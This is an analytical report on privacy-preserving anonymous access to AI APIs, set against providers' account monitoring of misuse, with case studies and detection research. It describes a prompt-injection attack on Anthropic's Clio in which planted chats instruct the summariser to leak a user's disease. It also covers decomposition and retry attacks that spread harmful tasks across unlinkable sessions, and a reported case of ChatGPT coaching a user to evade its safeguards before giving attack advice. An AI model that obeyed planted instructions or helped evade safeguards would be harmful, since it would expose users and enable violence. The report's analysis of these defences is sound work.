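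### Paying for an answer of unknown length

A fixed-price ticket works well when every request costs about the same, but the cost of a language model's answer depends on its length, which nobody knows until the model has finished. Chainbound leaves this problem open. Crapis and Buterin solve it by charging the maximum price before each call and refunding whatever the answer didn't use.

The customer's software first chooses a secret number *k* and computes its hash. The customer then pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. The contract adds the hash to a public list of depositors. The list is a Merkle tree, which means that a program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one short number represents the whole list. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs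 to a list of a million depositors.

With each call, the customer sends a zero-knowledge proof that they know a secret whose hash is on the list. The provider learns that the caller is one of the depositors but not which one, so the caller's anonymity set is all the depositors. Deposits are public, but later calls don't reveal which deposit paid for them.

The same proof shows that the customer can afford the call. The customer's software numbers the calls *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If *D* is the deposit, *C*max the most that one call can cost, and *R* the total refunds received so far, the proof must show that

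(*i* + 1) · *C*max ≤ *D* + *R*

The left side is what the customer would have spent, including this call, if every call had cost the maximum. The right side is the deposit plus the refunds so far. The provider learns that the inequality holds but not the call's number or the customer's balance. After answering, the provider signs a refund for the difference between *C*max and the actual cost.

Suppose a customer deposits 100 dollars, the maximum charge per call is 1 dollar, and each call costs 20 cents, so 80 cents is refunded each time. If the customer waits for each refund before making the next call, the sums are as follows.

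| Call | *i* | Maximum possible spending, (*i* + 1) · *C*max | Refunds so far, *R* | Deposit plus refunds, *D* + *R* | Can the customer make the call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 100th | 99 | 100 | 79.20 | 179.20 | Yes |
| 496th | 495 | 496 | 396.00 | 496.00 | Yes |
| 497th | 496 | 497 | 396.80 | 496.80 | No |

With refunds, the customer can make 496 calls instead of 100. These calls cost $99.20 in total. The remaining 80 cents would cover four more, but the customer can't use it because the next call might cost a full dollar. A program that sends many calls at once can send 100 before the first refund arrives, and then has to wait for two refunds before sending another.

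By the 496th call, the proof has to check 495 signed refunds. Crapis and Buterin therefore offer a second version, in which the provider adds each refund to a single encrypted total that it cannot read. A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found a flaw in this version. Each customer sent back the same encrypted total that the provider had just signed, so the provider could recognise the total without reading it and link one call to the next. In a simulation, the engineer recovered every customer's complete chain of calls. Crapis and Buterin responded by having the customer's software re-scramble the total before each call.

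The engineer would prefer to drop refunds. Customers would choose a maximum answer length from a few fixed sizes, such as 256 or 512 tokens, and pay a flat price for it. The engineer estimates that this would cost them 20 to 40 percent more, because they would pay for length they didn't use. In return, the system would be simpler and would leak less information through the timing and size of refunds. It would also prevent providers from overstating the cost of a call to keep part of the refund, which an anonymous customer can't dispute without giving up anonymity.

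### Spending the same credit twice

A customer might try to use call number 7 twice to get two answers for one payment. The provider can't see the number, but each call includes a nullifier, which the customer's software calculates from the secret *k* and the call number. Using the same number again produces the same nullifier, so the provider notices the repeat. The repeated nullifier doesn't identify the customer, but Crapis and Buterin designed the system so that the two messages together do.

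Each call number defines a straight line, *y* = *k* + *a* · *x*, where *k* is the customer's secret and the slope *a* is a hash of *k* and the call number. With each call, the customer sends one point on the line. The point's *x* is a hash of the message, so two different messages sent under the same call number give two different points on the same line. Those two points are enough to calculate the line and therefore *k*, whereas one point is not, because many lines pass through it.

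Suppose all calculations are modulo 97, the secret is 42 and the slope is 15. A first message with *x* = 3 gives *y* = 42 + 15 × 3 = 87. The provider can't work out the secret from the point (3, 87) alone, because each of the 97 possible secrets has a slope that fits. For example, a secret of 12 with a slope of 25 also gives 12 + 25 × 3 = 87.

If the customer reuses the call number for a second message with *x* = 8, then *y* = 42 + 15 × 8 = 162, which leaves 65. The provider now has the points (3, 87) and (8, 65) and can solve for both unknowns:

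- The slope is (65 − 87) ÷ (8 − 3) = −22 ÷ 5. Modulo 97, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 39, because 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves 1. The slope is therefore −22 × 39 = −858, which leaves 15.
- The secret is 87 − 15 × 3 = 42.

Anyone who finds the secret can claim the cheat's deposit. They can also use it to compute the nullifiers for all the cheat's other calls and find those calls in the provider's records. An honest customer whose connection fails can safely resend the same message, because it produces the same point and reveals nothing new.

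Another participant in the online discussion asked what would stop a customer from using the service, then revealing their own secret *k* and taking the deposit back before the provider had collected its payment. The participant suggested freezing forfeited deposits for a time so that the provider could claim what it was owed.

The system is at an early stage. Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, built a demonstration of most of the proposal but left out the penalty for double spending, which would have made the proofs more complex and slower to generate. In November 2026, *zkAPI Turns Private API Billing Into a Proof and Settlement Test* (Smith, 2026) still described zkAPI, an Ethereum project built from the same parts, as experimental.

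### Tokens that give change

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a draft internet standard by two Google cryptographers, describes a system that handles varying prices without a blockchain. In its example, Alice buys 1,000 credits from an API provider, which blindly signs a token for that amount. When she makes a call that costs 50 credits, she reveals the token's nullifier and proves that the token holds at least 50 credits, without showing how many. The provider records the nullifier and blindly signs a new token for the remaining 950. It never learns this balance and can't recognise the new token when Alice spends it.

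The provider can also return part of what Alice spends. If she authorises 50 credits for an answer that turns out to cost 30, she receives a token worth 970. This handles answers of unknown length, much as Crapis and Buterin's refunds do, but Alice needs no public deposit. If she tries to spend a token twice, the provider finds the nullifier in its records and refuses. Since it checks every token before it serves the request, it doesn't need to identify or punish her. But Alice has to wait for her change before making another call, unless she holds several tokens.

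Even a provider with unlimited computing power cannot link Alice's calls using the tokens themselves. According to the draft, however, the provider still sees her network address, the time and the amount she spends. A token can also carry a label that the provider reads at each use. If every customer had a different label, the provider could follow each customer from purchase to last call, so the draft recommends that services wanting full unlinkability give many customers the same label.

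### Other ways to hide the sender

A customer can be identified by their network connection as well as their payment, and some systems focus on hiding the connection. ProxyGPT, a research prototype, passes each query to a volunteer, whose computer submits it to the chatbot. The provider sees the volunteer's network address instead of the user's, and the user gets cryptographic evidence that the answer came from the chatbot. But the volunteer's computer handles the text, so the user has to trust a stranger with it. Pham and colleagues also note that if the volunteers are themselves the users, the provider might know everyone in the anonymity set by name, which would make it easier to match a prompt to its author.

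Liao's system, funion, protects against a stronger opponent, one who can watch the whole network. It uses a mixnet, a chain of relays that makes all packets the same size, delays each one by a random time, and adds dummy packets. A packet that has already waited ten seconds is no more likely to leave in the next second than one that has just arrived, so the opponent can learn little about the order in which packets entered a relay by watching them leave.

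A query in funion takes five trips through the mixnet. The user stores the encrypted input on one server and sends a second server permission to read it. The second server fetches the input, runs the model and stores the answer in a new place, where the user collects it. The second server holds each answer until one of a few fixed times, because the exact processing time could hint at the prompt's length. Users have to trust that no attacker controls too many relays and that the second server runs the model correctly.

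Commercial proxies are simpler and much easier to find. Pham and colleagues list Brave Leo, DuckAI, Venice and PayPerQ among them and compare them to a VPN for prompts. OpenGradient, which offers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, uses two intermediaries. According to its *Privacy by design*, a relay receives the customer's network address but can't read the encrypted text, and a gateway in sealed hardware can read the text but doesn't receive the address. However, according to OpenGradient's *Privacy Policy*, the company uses account and billing information to charge customers and prevent abuse, so it knows who they are. Customers therefore rely on OpenGradient's own relay and hardware to keep their identities separate from their prompts.

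Blind-signed payment would remove that reliance, but proxies have been slow to adopt it. In November 2025 a user asked Venice to let customers pay with blind-signed notes, in a request titled *rsa blind signature authorisations*. The notes would come in uniform amounts, because an unusual amount would identify the buyer. Venice listed the request as "backlog".

| System | Whom the user has to trust | Added delay | Main cost |
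|---|---|---|---|
| Open Anonymity | The browser program, the verifier's hardware, and whoever hides the network address | Very little, according to Liu | University funding in May 2026 |
| Zero-knowledge credits | The proof software, and the provider to pay refunds honestly | Time to generate a proof for each call | A deposit that the customer can't use elsewhere |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | The token software, and whoever hides the network address | One exchange with the issuer per call | Permanent storage of spent nullifiers |
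| ProxyGPT | A volunteer who handles the text | Slower than popular chatbots | Volunteers' time and computers |
| funion | Enough honest relays, and the server that runs the model | Random delays on five trips | Dummy traffic and extra servers |
| Commercial proxies | The proxy company, or its relay and gateway not to cooperate | One or two extra stops | The proxy's fee |

The cryptography behind tickets takes almost no time. Chainbound cites a test of the Privacy Pass code in the Brave browser, which signed 30 tokens in about 1.2 milliseconds and redeemed 30 in about 0.85 milliseconds, while a model may take seconds to answer. The code uses a newer method than RSA. A service also has to check each token against its list of spent ones, which may take longer if the list is on another server.

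Anonymous Credit Tokens need more data, but still very little. Each token is 192 bytes. For balances of up to about 1,000 credits, Schlesinger and Katz's formula gives a proof of 1,728 bytes for each purchase, about as much as a page of plain text. The provider stores 32 bytes for every token spent, or 32 gigabytes for a billion calls.

Hiding the prompt as well as the sender can be much slower. Mao and colleagues cite a method in which several servers jointly run a model without any of them seeing the input, and it could take 20 minutes to write a 64-word sentence. Sealed hardware avoids most of this delay. The published overhead figures for funion are Liao's theoretical estimates for an open-weight model, Llama-3-70B, not measurements. The evidence that anonymity adds little overhead is therefore good for tickets but weaker for the more ambitious designs.

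### What the provider can still do

A provider can still refuse an anonymous query or cancel its key mid-session. But the customer can then exchange another ticket for a new key, and nothing in the new key connects it to the cancelled one. Someone with 20 tickets can get 20 unconnected keys this way. The issuer can't prevent this by refusing to sell tickets to offenders, because it knows who obtained tickets but not whose ticket led to the cancelled key.

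The provider can also block the station or proxy that supplies the keys, which stops the offender but cuts off every honest customer of the same service. A service with more customers hides each of them better, but blocking it also cuts off more innocent people.

None of these designs carries a penalty over to the next session, except for the second deposit that Crapis and Buterin would let a provider destroy. A person who returns with a new key looks like a new customer to the provider, unless their network address or the text of their queries links them to an earlier session.

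## The case for monitoring accounts

A provider that cannot recognize returning customers has to judge each person by a single conversation. Providers argue that they can seldom tell what someone intends from one conversation, especially in biology, where the knowledge needed for a vaccine can also help make a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes this argument and describes cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while capable ones ask questions that a legitimate scientist might also ask.

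Even an honest user may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of people to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a chatbot had asked them about their purpose, they would have sincerely given an innocent answer.

Anthropic concludes that filters on individual requests are not enough for advanced biology. It also wants account history, which shows what else a customer has asked, and institutional signals, such as an employer or funder, which show whom the work is for. It wants to keep some data so that an analyst can review past activity once something seems wrong.

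The company makes the same argument about other kinds of misuse. A cell developing guided rockets and missiles in northern Yemen split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

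A Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to these personas. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange.

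A third example is less convincing. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request price quotes, draft tenders and look up suppliers, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to get round European trade controls. Anthropic presents the case as hard to detect because each request seemed mundane, but a classifier could have caught the briefings in a single session.

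### From automated flag to ban

Software usually detects possible misuse first. At OpenAI, an automated system flags an account, and human reviewers then decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). At Anthropic, a threat-intelligence team investigates serious cases, which may begin with a single blocked request or with the team's own search. The team recently searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

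Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same operator. In one case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. An analyst who looked at each account alone would have flagged only the ninth, and the group could have kept using the other eight.

Anthropic says that when it disrupts a weapons operation, it bans every account it can link to the people behind it. Linking accounts therefore makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong link can get someone banned who never misused their account. Anthropic does reverse some bans on appeal, but the earlier figures don't include how many of those bans began with a wrong link.

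After a ban, Anthropic watches for new accounts from the same people and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers. It also warns other AI companies, since the same people often use several models. The dating-app studio, for example, used other companies' models to suggest replies and make profile pictures. In some cases Anthropic also informs the authorities. If the customer had been anonymous, a warning could still describe the methods and prompt wording, but it would contain no account or payment card for another company to look up.

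### How long the evidence lasts

Investigators can look back only as far as the provider's records go. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can keep ordinary chats in their history indefinitely, and OpenAI and Anthropic generally remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days. The table lists the exceptions and the main rules for other data. Google's rules and OpenAI's rule for its API are the versions published in 2025.

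| Provider | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days for incognito chats, and for all prompts and answers from its most capable models | On commercial plans, up to two years for chats that classifiers flag and seven years for the classifiers' scores; nothing stored under zero data retention, which is no longer available for the most capable models |
| OpenAI | 30 days for temporary chats and for API records kept to detect abuse | Longer if the law or a security investigation requires it; nothing stored for API customers with zero data retention |
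| Google | 18 months by default for chats in the Gemini app; 55 days for API records kept to detect abuse | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen; 72 hours if the user turns off chat history |

Thirty days of stored chats is enough to reconstruct a fast cyber attack. That may not be enough for a weapons project that lasts months, because the provider may have deleted the early chats by the time someone notices the project. Anthropic keeps flagged chats longer, but that helps only if a classifier flagged something at the time. Anthropic argues that the individual requests often look innocent, and in those cases no chat is flagged.

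Providers balance investigation and privacy differently, and nobody has published evidence that they catch much less misuse when they keep data for 30 days rather than 55 days or 18 months.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

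| Case | Access | Length of use | Safeguard response | Ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Virus research at a military institute | A platform for dozens of researchers, which used US servers, resellers and false accounts | Found in May 2026; access resumed within days of the ban | Classifier blocked the requests; the platform had a way to send refused prompts to a competitor's model | No single rule named; the platform evaded regional blocks |
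| 2. Virus research by one scientist | A rented US server and a privacy-focused email service | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to the weakest ones | No single rule named; the scientist evaded regional blocks |
| 3. Grant application for virus research | A reseller relay with more than a dozen customers | About an hour for the application | Classifier let it through | No single rule named |
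| 4. Toxin research with a medical aim | From a region Anthropic does not serve | Not stated | Largely allowed, by design | Region evasion |
| 5. Toxin research for a national programme | From a region Anthropic does not serve | Not stated, but the work included quarterly reports | Largely allowed, by design | Region evasion |

In the first case, the classifier had already blocked the grant application when the investigation began. Reviewers looked further because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. That clue came from one document, so a provider could have found it in an anonymous query too. The reviewers then traced the accounts to a platform that served many virologists and was built to get around Anthropic's controls, which would have been harder if the queries had been anonymous.

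The operator of the platform regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers also continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no stored text from them to examine.

The scientist in the second case used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. The company estimates that these weaker models gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers were therefore the most effective protection, and because they work within a single session, they would work equally well on anonymous queries. The account history added evidence that one person had spent weeks planning a programme of experiments while taking care to hide who they were.

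The third case shows that an account does not always correspond to one person. The relay's customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, all through one account. Investigators could still link the relay to a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, because its operators had logged in through the same proxies. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 5 drafted one customer's entire grant application, and the classifier did not flag it because the stated aim was benign.

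In the two toxin cases, the classifier allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports, which is suspicious but could also be a way to protect unpublished results. Anthropic banned the researchers for evading its regional restrictions, and it could have banned anyone else in the same country for that reason, even if they used Claude only for harmless work.

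The five cases therefore support only part of the providers' argument. Account and institutional signals gave investigators reasons for suspicion that the classifiers had missed, but didn't show what anyone intended. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, on the military institute: "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Anthropic concluded that it should offer advanced biology only through trusted access, which depends more on vetting people in advance than on monitoring them afterwards.

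### A spy campaign and a propaganda campaign

Cyber attacks leave more evidence than laboratory research. Anthropic found that a group it links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard used Claude at nearly every stage of an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they could not. The group also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests to pages that installed spyware, and it stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

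OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that were used to write comments and make cartoons blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted this material beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

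The following table sorts the clues in these two cases by where an analyst could find them.

| Source of the clue | Russian espionage | Chinese influence operation |
|---|---|---|
| A single session | Requests to rewrite malware after a security product detected it, or to run commands on a victim's systems | Requests for comments in the voices of invented Americans; an uploaded work report on avoiding detection by social media platforms |
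| The account or linked accounts | The range of targets, the connections among the tools, and an operator's alias | Prompts in Chinese for posts in English, VPN connections, and the same tasks repeated across the group |
| Outside the provider | Public reporting on Midnight Blizzard; a Microsoft report on the hotel method | Posts on X that contained the generated text and images |

Rewriting malware to escape detection looks suspicious even in a single session, so a classifier would have a fair chance of recognising it without an account. An account's combined history also shows the scale of the campaign and its targets, so that someone can warn them, and it helps identify the attackers. Anthropic argues that skill no longer indicates who is behind an attack, because one person with AI can now run a campaign that used to need a team. Investigators therefore have to rely more on aliases, servers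 and habits. The company doesn't disclose which clue first led it to the Russian group.

Account history can also point to the wrong party. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the key's record mixed the company's legitimate work with the thieves' attacks.

The influence operation better supports the case for linking. Many Americans complain about data centres and electricity prices, so one comment does not prove coordination, and a batch of 20 could come from a marketing agency. The uploaded work report revealed the purpose, but OpenAI needed the accounts to connect it to the comments. If the operators had used a new anonymous key for each task, OpenAI could still have searched X for the text its models had written, but it would have had no account to ban.

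The ban probably prevented little harm, because OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified attracted little or no attention. The company has continued to look for such campaigns, and in August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake index of countries' "sovereignty", according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026).

### Summaries in place of transcripts

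Monitoring would be less intrusive if analysts could study patterns of use without reading anyone's chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to do this. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its four main stages:

1. A small language model reads each chat and writes a short description of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out personal details.
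2. Another program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones together, and discards groups that are too small (with fewer than 50 chats, for example).
3. A larger language model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. A further model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

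Clio can reveal misuse spread over many accounts. When Anthropic introduced it in 2024, the company reported that Clio had exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each account's requests had looked harmless, but the group was conspicuous. A provider could run the same analysis on anonymous queries, because the grouping depends on text. To ban the spammers, however, the provider would have to trace the grouped queries back to their accounts.

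The summaries can also leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person discussed with Claude. The attacker writes 49 chats with the same details, so Clio is likely to group them with the target's chat. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio keeps the group only if it includes the target's chat. The 49 chats also contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the disease mentioned in the other chat. The attacker then looks for the disease in the published summary.

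The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio. They used 1,000 public chats and 100 invented medical chats, which served as targets one at a time. They let the attacker decline to answer when no summary matched. They also ran the system with several families of language model.

| Models running Clio | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Correct | Expected correct for the same targets without Clio |
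|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 64 | 13 |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 17 | 4 |

The Claude figures matter more for Anthropic's users, because Anthropic designed Clio's instructions for its own models. The success rate also falls as the number of chats grows, and Anthropic designed Clio to work on millions of chats. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attack on the Claude version exposed only 2 percent of targets, though it was right about all of those. The researchers left out the final privacy check in these tests, but they examined it separately and found it missed major leaks.

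Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it let outside researchers use the system in a pilot project and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an attacker who can both insert chats and see the summaries. Their experiment shows that aggregation alone gives weak privacy protection, though it doesn't show that anyone has attacked the real system. An anonymous account would not have protected the targets, because the attack uses the text of a chat and facts the attacker already knows.

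### Tumbler Ridge and the police

In the most disputed example of account monitoring, monitoring found the right person but did not prevent the crime. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

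OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary confirmed in her letter that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers found a breach of the rules on violence but no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police. The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

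In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts from the attacker's chats. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the article, in which ChatGPT tells the user of the second account how to word requests to avoid its safeguards and then gives advice about an attack. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to the agency's requests for comment. If the excerpts are genuine, the single-session safeguards failed as well.

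O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the original account to the police. Under its revised criteria for a referral, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, but it could have given the police a lead. An unlinkable service could have blocked the same conversation but would have had no account details to give the police.

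Providers can't refer every alarming chat to the police, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 percent of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It will flag 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Now suppose reviewers use account histories to clear 99 percent of the innocent people but also mistakenly clear 20 percent of the planners. That leaves 36 planners and 500 innocent people, so about one in 15 of the remaining flags is correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why providers value a second source of evidence, and why even a careful process would send the police mostly innocent names and miss some attackers.

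British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Survivors and witnesses have also sued. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney also said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but The Canadian Press later reported that it was unclear whether he meant a bill his government had already introduced.

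Under that bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, a covered chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being. The operator would also have to file a safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about a risk of serious violence, and reports how many times it has told them. The bill contains no express duty to notify the police of such a risk.

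An anonymous service could carry out the first duty because it needs only the current conversation. It could probably meet the second too, because the words "if any" allow an operator to have no criteria. A stronger law that required operators to name dangerous users would be much harder to comply with under unlinkable inference. As of December 5, 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

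Civil-liberties critics think the bill already goes too far. An Epoch Times commentary on its AI provisions warns against turning chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police, and argues that unclear obligations and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will make companies overcautious. The concern is reasonable, since a company that fears blame for the next attack has little reason to protect the 500 innocent people in the example above.

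### What outsiders can verify

Most of the evidence for account monitoring comes from the companies that do it. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic publishes claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. The complaint applies most to the biological cases, where Anthropic withheld almost everything an outsider would need to check its claims. It had good reasons, because the scientists may be innocent and the details could be dangerous, but its argument for account signals depends mainly on these cases.

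Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before publication, which is a weaker check than reading the chats it relies on. Weber also told Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. That goes further than Anthropic, which says it does not assert any intent to harm.

Outsiders can check more of the other cases. Anthropic published web domains and network addresses that the dating-app studio had used, so other companies can compare them with their own records. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi method two months before Anthropic did. X appears to have suspended, on its own initiative, a set of connected fake accounts in a second Chinese campaign from OpenAI's report. These checks confirm that the operations existed, but not how the AI companies found them or whether linking sessions was necessary.

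Both companies also have a stake in what they report. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs, some of them its competitors, of copying its models, and the second Chinese campaign spread false claims about OpenAI. This is a reason to want an independent auditor with access to the records, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

The other common objection is that the reports describe only the people who were caught. Anthropic states that it chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of misuse it finds. The selection also favours account monitoring, because a company that searches accounts will mostly find people who leave traces in them. Someone who needed only one careful session, or who used a partner with zero data retention, may never appear.

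The search that found 35 research efforts is somewhat better evidence, because it covered a defined period and included harmless work. But it could find only researchers whom Anthropic could connect to a state institution. The second Tumbler Ridge account is a rare case in which the public knows what a provider missed, and it became known only because OpenAI had a name to search for after a crime.

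## Whether detecting misuse requires linking sessions

Threat reports show that account histories help investigators, but not whether investigators could have detected the misuse without them. The answer largely determines how much anonymous access would reduce safety. The reduction would be small if refusals and classifiers working from a single session catch the misuse that matters, but large if harm becomes visible only across many sessions. The worry is that a person can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless. Since 2025 researchers have tested detectors on simulated projects of this kind, mostly in cyber security.

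### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one user in a million is a misuser, and a provider notices a kind of session that is three times as likely to come from a misuser as from an innocent person. By Bayes' rule, the provider should triple its odds that the user is a misuser. If it can link *n* such sessions to one person, it triples the odds *n* times, to about 3ⁿ to 1,000,000.

| Linked sessions | Odds of misuse | Probability |
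|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1,000,000 | 0.0003 percent |
| 5 | 243 to 1,000,000 | 0.02 percent |
| 10 | 1 to 17 | 6 percent |
| 13 | 1.6 to 1 | 61 percent |
| 15 | 14 to 1 | 93 percent |

Without links, the provider sees 15 separate sessions, each with odds of about three in a million of coming from a misuser, and has no reason to single out any of them. One session would be as convincing as the 15 linked ones only if a misuser were about 14 million times more likely than another user to produce it. Few sessions meet that standard, because people also ask alarming questions out of curiosity, for a novel or for work.

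This calculation applies to identifying a misuser, which a provider has to do before it bans someone or calls the police. The provider needs much less evidence to refuse a dangerous request. It can decline to give anyone the recipe for a nerve agent, however unlikely a particular person is to use it.

The multiplication also assumes that sessions are independent, meaning that one session doesn't help predict the next among misusers or among innocent people. Real sessions aren't independent. A virologist, for example, asks about viruses every week because of their job. Suppose that every million people include one misuser and 1,000 innocent people whose jobs produce such sessions as often as misuse does. A long history can rule out almost everyone else, but it can't distinguish the misuser from these 1,000. The odds of misuse therefore never rise above 1 to 1,000, even after 100 linked sessions.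 Only a different kind of evidence, such as proof of where someone works, can raise or lower them further.

Counting only the suspicious sessions causes another error. Suppose that 1 percent of innocent people's sessions look suspicious, compared with 3 percent of misusers' sessions. A heavy user with 15 suspicious sessions out of 1,500 matches the innocent rate. Each of the other 1,485 sessions is weak evidence of innocence, and together they outweigh the 15 suspicious ones.

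### What one session can show

Detectors that work within a session have become good at recognising open misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. When set to flag at most 5 percent of benign records, the classifier caught 93.1 percent of harmful excerpts from agents' work. A general-purpose model that read the text caught 72.7 percent. The classifier slowed the service by only 0.6 percent in one test, so a provider could run it on every query, anonymous or not.

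But the excerpts in this test contained a harmful request or harmful help that someone could label, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle requests that look harmless. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would also mean 50,000 flags per million benign sessions, which is far too many to review by hand or to punish with bans.

A single session can also contain a long history. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including some in which a user spread a harmful task over one conversation. On those tasks, monitors that judged what the agent did as well as what it read had an AUC of 0.95, meaning a 95% chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. An anonymous service that issues one key per session could use the same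 monitors as long as the misuser doesn't start a new conversation, since all the evidence is inside the current one.

A long project also has to get past many single-session checks. If it needs ten answers and each request has an 80 percent chance of getting through, all ten get through only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). This protection depends on the misuser having just one try at each. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a formula for repeated tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *r*, and the misuser makes up to *R* tries at each of *n* requests, the chance of getting all the answers is

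[1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*]^*n*

With three tries at each request, the chance rises from 11 to 92 percent. An account lets the provider count the refusals and ban the user before most of those tries. An anonymous user can restart the count by using another ticket. Linking refusals may therefore matter more than linking prompts. Some cryptographers have designed ways to carry a hidden suspicion score from one anonymous session to the next.

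### Tests with a known user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares judging requests one at a time with judging a user's history. Its test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, began with 4,800 machine-written questions about hazardous subjects. The researchers kept a question only if strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cyber security. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. When the researchers spread each question over several requests, it answered 50.6 percent correctly.

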